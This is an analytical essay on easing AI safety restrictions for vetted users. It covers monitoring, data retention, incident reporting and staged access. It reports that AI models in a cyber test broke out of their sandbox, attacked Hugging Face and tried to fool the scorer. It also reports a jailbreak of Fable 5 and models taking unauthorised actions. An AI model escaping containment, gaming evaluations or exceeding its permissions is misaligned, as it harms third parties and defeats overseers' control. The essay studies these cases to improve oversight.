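When Hugging Face published its account of the attack, it didn't know who was responsible and said it matched the AI-driven attackers the industry had been predicting. The incident seemed to show criminals using AI, but it was a laboratory accident. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruders were its own models, which it had been testing with reduced refusals.

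OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which models try to turn software flaws into working exploits. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that protect its public products. The models had no direct internet access, but they could download software through a shared internal service. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet, where they looked for ways to cheat on the test.

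METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI at first said the models were trying to steal the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

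Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The model that did most of the damage was also an internal prototype trained to be highly persistent. Because these unusual conditions occurred together, the incident can't show how much the reduced refusals contributed.

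The incident is also a poor guide to what would happen if a developer eased a restriction for customers. OpenAI reports that its production classifiers would have flagged the models' answers as unsafe. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software around its public coding product reduced the models' tendency to break into outside systems by a factor of more than 100. Some of these protections would normally still apply to vetted customers.

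But the incident does reveal a harm that the earlier sum for weighing an easing left out. That sum counted only attackers who get through vetting, and here nobody intended an attack. An honest security team could give a permissive model a hard task, powerful tools and plenty of time, and the model could break into someone else's system. The sum therefore needs another term:

*Expected harm from accidents = admitted defenders × chance of an accident for each × loss per accident*

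In the earlier example, a programme admitted about 9,490 defenders and brought them benefits worth $19 million a year. If each defender had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 million accident in a year, the expected harm would be about $9.5 million a year, or half the benefit. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a small risk per person adds up across thousands of users. Stricter vetting would prevent few of these accidents because the users are honest. Limiting which systems the model can reach and having a second model review risky actions would prevent more.

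### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, the version for trusted partners, which had fewer safeguards. Three days later the US government imposed export controls on both. It had learned that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The order barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

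The suspension therefore also cut off the vetted defenders who were using Mythos 5. Some US organisations regained access to that model after government approval on 26 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July, after 19 days. The Council on Foreign Relations argued that the restrictions caused widespread uncertainty in the cybersecurity market and risked wasting a brief opportunity to secure American networks.

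Anthropic's tests suggested that the reported output from the bypass added almost no risk. Several weaker models could find the same flaws, and all eight models that Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

In June, there was no agreed way to judge how serious such a bypass was. Anthropic published the severity scale described earlier only after Fable 5's return, and it would give a bypass this weak the lowest rating. With such a standard, officials could have asked for the comparison with weaker models first, and perhaps left Fable 5 online while Anthropic repaired the filter. The comparison would have been quick because it only required giving other models the same code.

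The standard would have worked only if officials trusted whoever applied it. Anthropic ran the comparison and drafted the scale, and it had a strong interest in a low rating. CAISI could have repeated the comparison and scored the bypass itself.

It would also have needed to test more than the examples in Amazon's report. The technique may have produced only flaws that other models can find so far, but it might also produce flaws that are harder to find. A tester should apply it to tasks that only the restricted model can do, and give the lowest rating only if it fails on those tasks. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to its most capable models, which is reassuring, but officials had to decide before they had that evidence.

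Even a perfect rating might not have prevented the suspension. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the government was reportedly also worried that unauthorised people had gained access to restricted models, and a jailbreak scale does not measure stolen or shared access. That worry would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, although Amazon's report concerned only Fable 5.

A standard would probably have helped most with deciding when to lift the controls. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Another developer couldn't learn from that what its model would have to pass. If the government had named the required test on 12 June, Anthropic would have known what to fix, and outsiders could have judged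 whether the redeployment was justified.

The classifier that Anthropic added for Fable 5's return blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but for two months it also wrongly blocked more harmless coding. It was meant to prevent something that users could already do with weaker models and that Anthropic largely permitted with Fable 5.1.

Anthropic's reaction to one vivid case is understandable. But before releasing the new classifier, it could have measured how many harmless requests the classifier would block and how well it stopped variations on the technique, then compared those results with the small risk it had found.

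### Biologists whose requests looked ordinary

Anthropic's September report also describes five cases of biological research that worried the company. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. It withholds the names of their institutions and countries. Many of their requests looked like normal scientific work when read individually.

| Research | What looked ordinary | What raised concern | What happened |
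|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Civilian researchers wanted help with a grant application | The plan was to make the virus spread more easily, at a military institute | A classifier blocked the requests, and an investigation led to bans |
| Bird flu | A researcher in a credible institution planned studies and analysed data | The work involved adapting the virus to mammals | The researcher used Anthropic's weakest models for weeks |
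| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | The stated aim was to weaken a virus | The same knowledge could help strengthen one | Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
| Animal venoms | The researcher was looking for painkillers and other drugs | Some of the molecules could paralyse | The work went largely unblocked until a ban for evading regional limits |
| Toxins | The projects had mostly medical aims | The researcher asked Claude to describe the agents vaguely in progress reports | The work went largely unblocked until a ban under the same regional rules |

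Checking professions would have done little to distinguish these biologists from others. Interviewing them might not have helped either, even if they had answered honestly. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists. Most thought they were doing basic or defensive research, because nobody had told them the programme's overall aim. A scientist in such a programme could pass an identity check, describe the work truthfully and still help to build a weapon.

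A user's institution is more informative, but it is still a crude signal. In the chikungunya case, the link to a military institute helped persuade Anthropic to investigate further, even though its classifier had already blocked the requests. But when Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A developer that excluded everyone at those institutions would mostly exclude people doing harmless work.

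This problem is worse because dangerous applicants are rare. Suppose 10,000 biologists apply for access and 10 of them are doing dangerous work. A warning sign based on applicants' institutions flags nine of the 10, but also 2% of the others, or about 200 people. Only about 1 in 23 of the flagged applicants would be dangerous. The sign is therefore a good reason to ask an applicant more questions, but not to refuse them automatically.

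It would make more sense to vet the project as well as the person. Many universities already have biosafety committees that ask which organism a scientist plans to use, how they will change it and in which laboratory. A developer could ask for the committee's approval and give access for that project only. This wouldn't stop a government that controls both the laboratory and the committee, so the developer would still need to consider who funds and oversees the work.

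Vetting also fails if the approved person isn't the one using the model. The account behind the orthopoxvirus application belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. The platform used by the chikungunya researchers disguised where its traffic came from and later sent more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse. An approval should therefore cover named users, prohibit resale and let the developer check that the work matches what it approved.

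Anthropic concludes that developers can safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only through programmes for trusted users, and it has since introduced one, the Life Sciences Verification Program. The five cases support part of that conclusion, because they show that a classifier can't reliably separate beneficial work from dangerous work when both involve the same requests. But nobody in these cases went through the proposed vetting, so the cases don't show that it would have worked. The venom and toxin bans enforced rules about location, which a scientist doing the same work in a permitted country would not have broken.

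The cases also don't show how often such research happens. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, and scientists who hid their work better would not appear among them. The cases can't show that Claude brought anyone closer to a weapon, either. In the bird flu case, Anthropic judged that its weakest models had mostly given clerical help with analysis and study design.

The investigation in the chikungunya case began because a classifier had blocked a request. If a developer eases its restrictions to allow such requests and also stops flagging them, it loses the alerts that could prompt similar investigations. The developer could instead keep the classifier running and have it report these requests without blocking them.

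### How incidents should count

An incident should first prompt a search for similar ones. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Anthropic began reviewing records of its own cyber tests. It found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models running without their usual safeguards had got into real computer systems. Ondrejka notes that two of the affected organisations hadn't detected the activity themselves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds another case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported it on 4 August.

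Such a search can turn a single case into a rate, as the re-examination of natalizumab patients did, if the developer publishes how many tests it examined. The equivalent for blocked defenders would be a survey asking a broad sample of security teams whether safeguards had obstructed their recent investigations and how many hours they lost. Ondrejka suggests tracking refusal rates on approved defensive work and how long authorised defenders wait for access. Those figures would show whether Hugging Face's experience was typical.

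People from outside the company should take part in the search. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. METR's work on the Hugging Face attack changed the explanation of the agents' motive, even though the investigators had only six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI to read the records. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident, so information about that comes from the company itself.

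An incident also tests a company's monitoring under real conditions. OpenAI's technical report describes several warnings before it connected its models to the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet | The leaders responsible for incident response didn't recognise its importance |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network | Staff traced this to the ExploitGym test and let it continue |
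| 5 July | An outage revealed that agents had taken control of the shared software service | OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the known flaw and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the test and linked its models to the attack the next day |

The tools gave useful warnings, but people didn't act on them strongly enough. A company has to show that it can end misuse as well as detect it. If OpenAI had judged its monitoring by the number of alerts, it could have counted 27 June as a success. A better measure is the time from the first alert to stopping the activity, which here was more than three weeks. The biology cases had a similar weakness. Anthropic detected the platform used by the chikungunya researchers and banned its accounts, but the operator was back within days.

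Finally, an incident can justify urgent temporary action before anyone knows how common the problem is. That depends on how likely the problem is to be serious and how much the action would cost. In the earlier example of a $5 billion attack, access brought defenders $19 million a year, and one admitted attacker caused $100 million a year in expected harm. If a reported bypass might give one attacker that access, suspending everyone's access is worthwhile only if the chance that it does is above 19%. For a $100 billion attack, the threshold falls to about 1%.

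A narrower restriction requires less evidence. If blocking only the reported technique would prevent the same harm and cost defenders a tenth as much, the threshold for the $5 billion attack falls from 19% to about 2%. Whoever suspends access should say what finding would end the suspension, since each further day harms defenders more. In Fable 5's case, the comparison with weaker models should have sharply lowered the estimated danger and weakened the case for keeping the public model offline.

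Pausing a company's own tests is easier to justify, because it takes nothing away from outside defenders. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day its review found that Claude might have reached the internet. After OpenAI halted ExploitGym, it did not automatically restart even its lower-risk cyber tests. Both companies could reasonably act before they understood the cause, because a mistaken pause would only have delayed some research.

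## Monitoring for misuse after access is widened

A developer that has eased restrictions can pause or reverse the change only once it notices that something has gone wrong. Drug regulators face the same difficulty. According to The Hospitalist, most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, so rare or slow side effects tend to appear only after doctors start prescribing the drug. Regulators use several methods to look for these effects because each method misses some of them.

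### How drug safety surveillance works

The simplest method relies on voluntary reports. A doctor or patient who suspects a side effect tells the FDA or the manufacturer, which must pass the report on to the FDA. This costs little and works well for a rare and striking harm, like the brain infection in people taking natalizumab. It works much less well for common illnesses, because a doctor whose 70-year-old patient has a heart attack may not suspect the painkiller the patient was taking. Most side effects go unreported, and neither these reports nor published case reports can show how often a side effect occurs.

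The FDA also searches for harm through its Sentinel system, which draws on insurance claims and medical records covering millions of people. Insurers and health systems keep their own records, run the same search program from the FDA, and mostly send back totals, not patients' files. Because the records include people who took a drug and stayed well, researchers can calculate how often a harm occurs and compare that rate with another drug's. But they usually have to decide beforehand which harm to search for, and they miss anything that never produced a bill or an entry in a medical record.

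A registry follows a defined group of patients, as the natalizumab programme did, so staff can ask everyone the same questions at fixed times. Registries usually lack a comparison group. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* covers 24 studies that followed patients after a drug or vaccine went on sale, and none had a comparison group. In one study, 40% of patients taking a drug for a digestive disease had some medical problem, but the study couldn't show how many would have become ill anyway.

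Surveillance of drugs after approval finds many safety problems. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, JAMA, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, 32% had had a safety event, meaning a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) or an FDA safety communication. HealthDay reports that only three of the 123 events were withdrawals and that the first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

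Safety events were 2.2 times as frequent among drugs with accelerated approval (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.21). We would expect this if regulators knew less about those drugs when they approved them. But the lower end of the interval is close to no difference, and drugs for serious diseases may have more side effects however carefully anyone tests them.

A later study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%) had a safety action after approval, the first after a median of 2.2 years. It also counted less serious label warnings, so the 69% isn't comparable with the 32%. Among drugs that later won ordinary approval, 79% had a safety action, compared with 55% of those that left the market. That difference could be due to chance, or it could be because doctors gave the successful drugs to more people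 for longer, so some of the others look safer only because fewer people took them.

AI developers can't wait two to four years for a first warning, because their models change every few months. But they can search their records much faster than a regulator can.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose a developer gives 3,000 vetted accounts a more permissive model and sees no misuse in a year. This is a realistic size for a programme. OpenAI said in April that it was expanding its own to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. The rule of thumb used earlier for experiments without a success gives an upper limit on the misuse rate, with 95% confidence:

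*Highest plausible misuse rate = 3 / (accounts watched × share of misuse that monitoring catches)*

If monitoring detects no misuse among 3,000 accounts and would have caught every case, the 95% upper limit on the misuse rate is about 1 in 1,000, or three accounts. If monitoring would have caught only 30% of cases, the limit rises to about 1 in 300, or ten accounts.

Whether such a limit is low enough depends on how much harm one attacker could do. In the worked example, each admitted defender gained $2,000, and each admitted attacker became 2 percentage points more likely to cause a major loss. The table shows the share of attackers at which expected harm equals benefit, and how many accounts would need a clean record to show the real share is lower.

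| Loss if the attack succeeds | Break-even share of attackers | Clean accounts needed if monitoring catches everything | Clean accounts needed if it catches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 | 50,000 |
| $5 billion | 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 | 500,000 |
| $100 billion | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 10 million |

A record of 3,000 clean accounts is too small even for the first row. In the last row, the developer would have to give millions of people access, and so take the risk it wanted to measure, before it could show that access was safe.

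A clean record is still evidence that attackers are rare, provided monitoring is good. Suppose the developer doesn't know whether attackers hold about 1 in 9,500 accounts, as in the worked example, or ten times that share. If monitoring catches all misuse, the chance of seeing none among 3,000 accounts is 73% in the first case and 4% in the second, so a clean record strongly favours the first. If monitoring catches only 30%, the chances are 91% and 39%, so a clean record favours the first only weakly.

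The formula also treats every account as if the developer had watched it for the whole year. An account admitted last week should count for very little, because an attacker can pass the vetting and then wait.

### Planted tests

The 30% figure is invented, and a developer can't find the real one by counting the misuse it catches. But it can estimate it by planting cases of misuse itself. Airports test screeners this way, adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of real luggage and checking whether the screeners notice. An AI developer could have testers open accounts, work normally for some weeks and then misuse the model against computers the developer owns. The staff who review flags wouldn't know which accounts belonged to testers.

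If monitoring catches 30 of 100 planted cases, the true detection rate is probably between 21% and 40%. A cautious developer would use the lower figure. If monitoring found no misuse in 3,000 accounts, the developer would then put the upper limit on the misuse rate at about 1 in 210 accounts. If the developer planted only ten cases and caught three, the range would be 7% to 65%, and the upper limit would be about 1 in 67.

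The mix of cases matters as much as the number. Suppose that 50 of the 100 testers are clumsy, and monitoring catches 45 of them. The other 50 spread their work over several accounts and many weeks, and monitoring catches five. The average detection rate is 50%, which gives a limit of 1 in 500. But if only attackers like those in the second group could cause a catastrophe, the relevant rate is 10% and the limit is 1 in 100.

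When monitoring is tested with planted misuse, the test should run until someone closes the account, because flagging an account doesn't stop the misuse. In the Hugging Face case, for example, OpenAI was slow to respond to early warnings.

Testers may not behave like real attackers, so it helps to estimate the detection rate from real cases too. Suppose victims, police and other companies identify ten misused accounts without the developer's help, and the developer had already flagged four of them. That suggests a detection rate of 40%. If the developer flagged 20 misused accounts altogether, the true total would be about 50. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking some fish and counting how many in the next catch are marked. The method probably overstates detection here, because careless attackers are easier for everyone to find.

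### What developers can see

Developers have rough equivalents of all three kinds of drug surveillance. Tips from victims and other companies resemble voluntary reports, automated searches of stored prompts and answers resemble Sentinel, and the list of vetted users is a registry.

Automated searches can find misuse that is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. Each version might look like an isolated odd question. When a search flags something, a human reviewer can use the context to decide whether it is misuse.

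Vetted users are harder to judge in this way because writing one exploit after another, which is a warning sign in an ordinary account, is routine for a penetration tester. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data at every level of its programme for vetted users, but the steps leading up to such an attack can look like an authorised test. Better clues would be who is using the account and which systems they are targeting. Anthropic already asks in-house and government red teams (staff who attack their own organisation's systems to test them) to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. If the teams also registered those systems, a program could flag activity against any other target.

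Criminals can also steal access. In one set of break-ins that Anthropic investigated, they stole a company's API key, a password that lets software use the model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The programme for vetted users requires organisations to replace such keys at least every seven days, so a thief would have to steal a new one each week. From 15 December, the programme's entry level will no longer allow long-lived keys.

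Threat reports describe what investigators found when they followed such leads. In the largest published collection, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The study also can't show how common misuse is, because it includes only banned accounts whose methods investigators knew well enough to classify.

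It is more useful as a guide to what monitoring should look for. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The number of attack techniques an account used was a poor indicator of its risk. One espionage group scored the maximum of 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, so a monitoring system that only counted techniques would have ranked it with them. The group stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out many stages of an attack without a human.

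Outside intelligence can reveal what happened after the model answered. Anthropic's September report describes how the Russian espionage group mentioned earlier took control of hotel Wi-Fi systems to put malware on guests' devices. Microsoft had described the same method in July. A company that sees someone asking a model to build malware has only part of the evidence, as does a company that sees the malware on victims' machines.

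Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many accounts in its trusted access programmes it has banned or caught misusing a model. The closest substitute is Anthropic's September report, covering December 2025 to August 2026, in which the company said it had found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. The only misuse case involving those models was illicit distillation, in which someone trains one model on another's answers.

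That is encouraging but weak evidence about vetted users. About 200 organisations had joined Project Glasswing by June. If monitoring detected no misuse of Mythos among them, the 95% upper limit on the share misusing it would be about 1 in 67 with perfect monitoring, or 1 in 20 if monitoring catches 30% of misuse. The report also ends before Anthropic opened its larger programme in October, which admits individuals as well as organisations. To calculate a better limit, outsiders would need a developer to publish the number of accounts, how long it monitored them, how much misuse it confirmed and how often its monitoring caught planted test cases.

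### Data retention and its exceptions

None of this monitoring works well if the developer deletes every conversation immediately, as many business customers want. Under an arrangement called zero data retention, the developer checks each request as it arrives and then discards it. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit this arrangement for its more permissive cyber models. It gave the same warning about access through other companies' platforms, where it may know less about the user and the purpose of a request.

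Since June, Anthropic has generally kept prompts to and answers from Fable and Mythos for 30 days, including those of business customers who previously had zero retention. It requires everyone in its programme for vetted cyber users to accept retention, which lets the company "detect bad actors", according to an earlier version of the programme's terms.

Keeping conversations for thirty days is a compromise. That would have covered the three weeks in which criminals used the stolen key, but it wouldn't cover a plan spread over two months. A developer that learns of an attack six weeks afterwards will already have deleted any conversation its systems didn't flag. The developer could keep a short record for longer, such as the account, the date and the type of task, without keeping the text.

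Customers have good reasons to object even to 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes feedback from more than 100 companies. Strict rules govern who may see privileged legal documents, non-public information and drug-safety reports. A company that lets a new supplier store its data may also have to notify all its own customers and change their contracts. Security teams also worry that their logs, which can contain passwords and details of unfixed flaws, would make a developer's archive attractive to thieves.

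Anthropic replies that, by default, none of its staff can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. The company also says it never trains on business customers' data without permission. These protections address the fear that staff will browse the data, but they don't help a bank whose rules forbid any outsider from seeing it. The Stack reported that the policy had put some customers off.

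In September Anthropic announced a different arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can keep the stored conversations in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and send any flags to the customer's staff, and no one at Anthropic has to review them. CX Today compares this to a design from OpenAI.

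Handing misuse alerts to the customer should work well against a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen password, because the customer wants to catch them too. It works badly if the customer is the one misusing the model, or is a reseller that doesn't ask what its clients are doing. The customer also needs staff to handle the alerts, as Help Net Security points out. A large bank can provide them more easily than a water company.

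Anthropic also can't judge its own monitoring well unless customers report how many flags were real. As Sentinel suggests, customers could keep the conversations but return summary figures, such as the number of flags, how many they confirmed and how quickly they acted. Anthropic could also require vetted accounts with relaxed safeguards to report any confirmed case of serious misuse.

The present exceptions to data retention are harder to defend, because Anthropic wrote when announcing the new system that checking each interaction separately and then discarding it is "not sufficient" to detect the most sophisticated misuse. In November the system was still not generally available, and eligible customers could use Fable with zero retention until it was. Customers with that exemption can also join the programme for vetted cyber users and use its more permissive models for internal work without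 retention.

Many exempt customers are probably large, regulated companies that are unlikely to plan an attack. But Anthropic warns that thieves steal business customers' credentials and that these thefts are hard to detect without monitoring. Until the new storage is ready, Anthropic could limit exempt customers to the ordinary safeguards, or at least publish how many vetted accounts have no stored logs. Any calculation based on a clean record should give little weight to accounts without stored logs.

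### Harm that no developer can see alone

Suppose a vetted user has a model write an exploit, which their access allows, and then gives the exploit to a criminal group. Three months later, the group uses its own computers to attack a hospital with it. The hospital's investigators find the exploit but don't know whether a model wrote it, or which one. The developer's logs recorded only permitted work, and the developer deleted them after 30 days.

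With shared incident reporting, investigators could send an exploit used in an attack to a central body, and each developer could search its records for a match. Developers could do this without keeping every conversation if they stored a fingerprint of each exploit a model writes, which is a short code calculated from the text that doesn't reveal it. However, an attacker can defeat a simple fingerprint by rewriting the exploit, which AI makes easy.

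Pooling reports would also expose attackers who divide their work. If four developers each investigate an account only after 20 suspicious requests, an attacker could send ten to each, 40 in total, without being investigated. The platform used by the chikungunya researchers divided requests between models in a similar way. Linking accounts at different companies is difficult when users are anonymous, but trusted access programmes already check identities and business registrations.

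Sharing counts would also make a clean record more informative. If five developers each had 3,000 vetted accounts with no misuse, the combined limit would be about 1 in 5,000 with perfect monitoring, just low enough for the $500 million attack in the table. This works only if the developers vet users to a similar standard and mostly admit different people. A security firm with accounts at all five should be counted once.

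Companies would also have to count the same things. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models regulated under the EU's AI Act, notes that the company's older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. If definitions can differ within one company, several companies are unlikely to use the same ones unless they agree on them first.

Companies that host and run AI models also have useful records. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require these companies, too, to secure their systems. They should also take part in incident reporting, because they can see some uses of open-weight models that the models' developers can't, although nobody would see use on an attacker's own computers.

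Victims may not report misuse because they want to protect their reputation, and developers may not report it because they fear lawsuits or a ban on their model. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, reduced a similar fear in aviation by collecting confidential reports from pilots and removing their names before sharing the lessons. An AI reporting scheme could handle most reports the same way, but it would need an exception for urgent dangers, where the developer has to know which account to close.

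In biology, waiting for reports of harm could mean waiting for an outbreak, so a monitoring scheme would have to collect reports of attempts. A company that makes DNA to order might refuse a suspicious request and take no further action. If it reported the refusal, AI developers could check whether the customer had used their models to design the sequence and whether they still had access.

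## Staged access with review dates and reversal triggers

Monitoring limits harm only if the developer acts on what it finds. Managers of fisheries, forests and wildlife have worked on this problem since the 1970s, under the name adaptive management. The ecologist C. S. Holling and colleagues set out the idea in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978). They argued that nobody can predict an ecosystem's response to a dam or a fishing quota well enough to settle the matter with one study beforehand, so managers should design policies that they can learn from. Carl Walters, a fisheries scientist, developed the mathematics in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986). The method has four steps:

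1. State at least two rival predictions about what a policy will do.
2. Choose an action for which the predictions differ.
3. Monitor the quantity they disagree about.
4. Change the action by a rule written before the results came in.

People often skip the second step. Suppose a fish stock stays small, either because boats catch too many fish or because the habitat supports only a few. If the quota never changes, both theories predict the same small stock, and the manager can watch it for 20 years without learning which is right. A deep cut in the quota for several years would distinguish them, at some cost to the fishing fleet. Walters used the term "active adaptive management" for accepting such a cost in order to learn. A passive manager picks whatever looks best now and learns only what that choice reveals.

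### Duck hunting in the United States

Duck hunting is the best-known case in which managers completed all four steps. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) explains how the agency has set hunting seasons since 1995. Biologists had long disagreed about whether hunting adds to ducks' deaths from other causes or is offset by fewer such deaths among the remaining ducks. A long season shrinks the population under the first theory but may do little harm under the second.

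The agency chooses from a short menu of seasons: closed, restrictive, moderate or liberal. Its aim for mallards is the largest total harvest over the long run, which requires keeping the population healthy. In the original method, each rival population model had a weight, meaning the probability that it was the best one. Every year the agency calculated the best season from the weights, the number of ducks and the state of their habitat. Each model then predicted the next count, and the agency adjusted the weights when the count came in:

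*New weight = old weight × probability the model gave to the actual count / the sum of the same product for all models*

One odd year shifts the decision without overturning it. Suppose two models start with a weight of 50% each. One predicts 7 million mallards and the other 8 million, and the standard deviation of the prediction error is half a million. If surveyors count 7.3 million, the first model's weight rises to 69%. If later counts support it equally strongly, its weight reaches 98% by the fifth year.

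A table worked out in advance determines the season. In 2024 surveyors estimated 6.61 million mallards and 5.16 million breeding ponds in the middle of the continent, and the table prescribed a liberal season for 2025. The same process prescribed a restrictive season for scaup, another kind of duck. In 2007 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service was still weighting rival mallard models. It now uses a single model for the mid-continent mallards and updates its estimates each year, including its estimate of how strongly hunting affects survival.

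One problem with the programme is that repeated liberal seasons teach the agency little about what a shorter season would do. The agency prescribed liberal seasons from 2002 to 2006 and again in 2024 and 2025. Hunters took about 11% of adult male mallards a year in the earlier period, and the agency expected the same share in 2025. An AI developer that eases a restriction for everyone at once has the same problem.

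Because of the pandemic, surveyors couldn't do their counts in 2020, and many couldn't in 2021. The agency used its models' estimates instead, which was reasonable after decades of counts. A developer whose monitoring fails in the second month of an easing has no such record, so it should pause the easing rather than rely on estimates.

The agency also had to reset a threshold when it changed what it was counting. In 2003 it agreed not to close the season while there were at least 5.5 million mallards. In 2008 it stopped including Alaska's birds in that count. Its first adjusted threshold, 5.25 million, would have caused 70% more closed seasons in the central states, so it chose 4.75 million, which kept the results about the same as before. A developer that changes its definition of misuse likewise has to recalculate any trigger that depends on it, or the trigger will become stricter or looser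 without anyone deciding it should.

A rule is tested when the result is unwelcome. According to a summary by the conservation group Ducks Unlimited, reproduced by HuntingLife, the 2026 count found 5.9 million mallards, the fewest in over 30 years, but the agency still expects to recommend liberal seasons for 2027–28. Several panelists in the group's *Waterfowl Season Outlook* blame drought and lost wetlands, not hunting. They may be right, though many of the group's supporters are hunters. Because everyone knew the rule before the count, a critic has to argue that the model is wrong and can't simply accuse officials of giving in to hunters.

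Until recently, the yearly regulations expired after each season, and hunting stayed illegal until the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service published new ones. It did so an average of only seven days before the season began, according to its *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026). Under a rule due to take effect in August 2026 unless it drew serious objections, the agency will issue the limits every three years, or sooner if its decision rules require a change. It will still assess the ducks every year. This saves work but removes a deadline that forced officials to act.

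### Why most adaptive plans never adapt

Few adaptive management projects get this far. *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems* (Walters, 1997) reviews 25 planning exercises that Walters took part in. Seven led to large experiments, only two of which he considered well designed. Managers often thought experiments too costly or risky, and some researchers saw them as a threat to their existing work. *Adaptive management of biological systems* (Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer, 2013) identifies 1,336 articles on the subject, of which 61 claimed to put the method into practice. Those 61 articles described 54 projects, and only 13 of the projects had published monitoring data. Some of the others may have adapted without publishing their data, but outsiders can't check whether they did.

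In *Adaptive Management in the Courts*, the legal scholars Ruhl and Fischman (2010) found a similar weakness in government plans. They concluded that US agencies mostly practised a watered-down version of adaptive management, closer to improvising than to planned learning. In 2007 a federal court rejected a plan to protect the delta smelt, a small Californian fish, from the pumps that draw water out of its habitat. The plan listed warning signs that would cause a group of experts to meet, but it didn't require anyone to reduce the pumping when the signs appeared.

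*Decision-Making Triggers in Adaptive Management* (Nie and Schultz, 2012) describes a trigger as a commitment, negotiated beforehand, to take a specified action if monitoring shows a specified result. By that definition, a developer's general right to withdraw access is not a trigger. Agencies have reason to avoid such commitments, since a badly chosen number can force a bad decision. The developer should therefore be able to revise its triggers at each review, with published reasons, but not after a result has set one off.

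### The AI programmes as staged experiments

Anthropic and OpenAI both give vetted users access in stages. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber now operates as Daybreak, and OpenAI added two tiers to it in August, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

| Programme or tier | What it opens | Who can join | Security duties |
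|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Verified organisations and individuals | Multi-factor login; keys replaced weekly |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations only, up to 75 users each | Also background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing connections |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations only, up to 25 users each, reviewed with the US government | Also single sign-on and protection against malware |
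| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals on several general models, but not on Astra | Verified defenders | Hardware security keys and extra account security for individuals |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Specialised cyber models, and fewer refusals on Astra | Defenders with separate approval | Stronger verification and access controls |
| OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind | Advanced biology questions | Approved organisations | Vetting is the main safeguard |

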